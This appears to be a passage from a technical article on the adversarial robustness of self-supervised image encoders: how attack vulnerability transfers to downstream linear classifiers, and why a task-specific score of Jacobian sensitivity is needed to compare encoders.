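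Çağatan and colleagues examined whether the robustness of current self-supervised encoders carries over to new datasets. Encoders that were vulnerable on ImageNet were generally still vulnerable when a linear classifier used their frozen embeddings for another task. Under attacks tailored to each image, MoCo v3 lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% on the new tasks. Under a single perturbation applied to all images, it lost 36% on ImageNet and 43% on the new tasks. An attack test on ImageNet is therefore a useful guide to how robust later linear classifiers will be, but it does not predict their accuracy on clean images.

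### Which directions to damp

The safest input directions to damp are those that no likely task needs, such as independent noise in each pixel and faint patterns that never occur in photographs. An encoder should keep its response to colour, orientation, small shapes and text unless its users are sure these will not matter, because a later classifier cannot restore a lost response, though it can ignore one it does not need. However, each direction the encoder keeps gives corruptions and attackers another way to move the embedding.

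A single summary of the Jacobian cannot tell whether an encoder has kept the right directions. Suppose two species differ by 1 in colour, and the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a second input. Compare two encoders with one output each:

| Encoder | Spectral and Frobenius norm | JER | Accuracy on the two species |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour + 0.1 × noise | 1.005 | 1 | almost 100% |
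| 0.1 × colour + noise | 1.005 | 1 | 52% |

The second encoder would be better for detecting a faulty camera from its noise. Each encoder's Jacobian is the same for both tasks, so any useful score has to include a description of the task. One such score divides the average squared response to changes that matter by the average squared response to changes that do not. For equal changes in colour and noise, this score is 100 for the first encoder and 0.01 for the second when colour matters, and the two values swap when noise matters.
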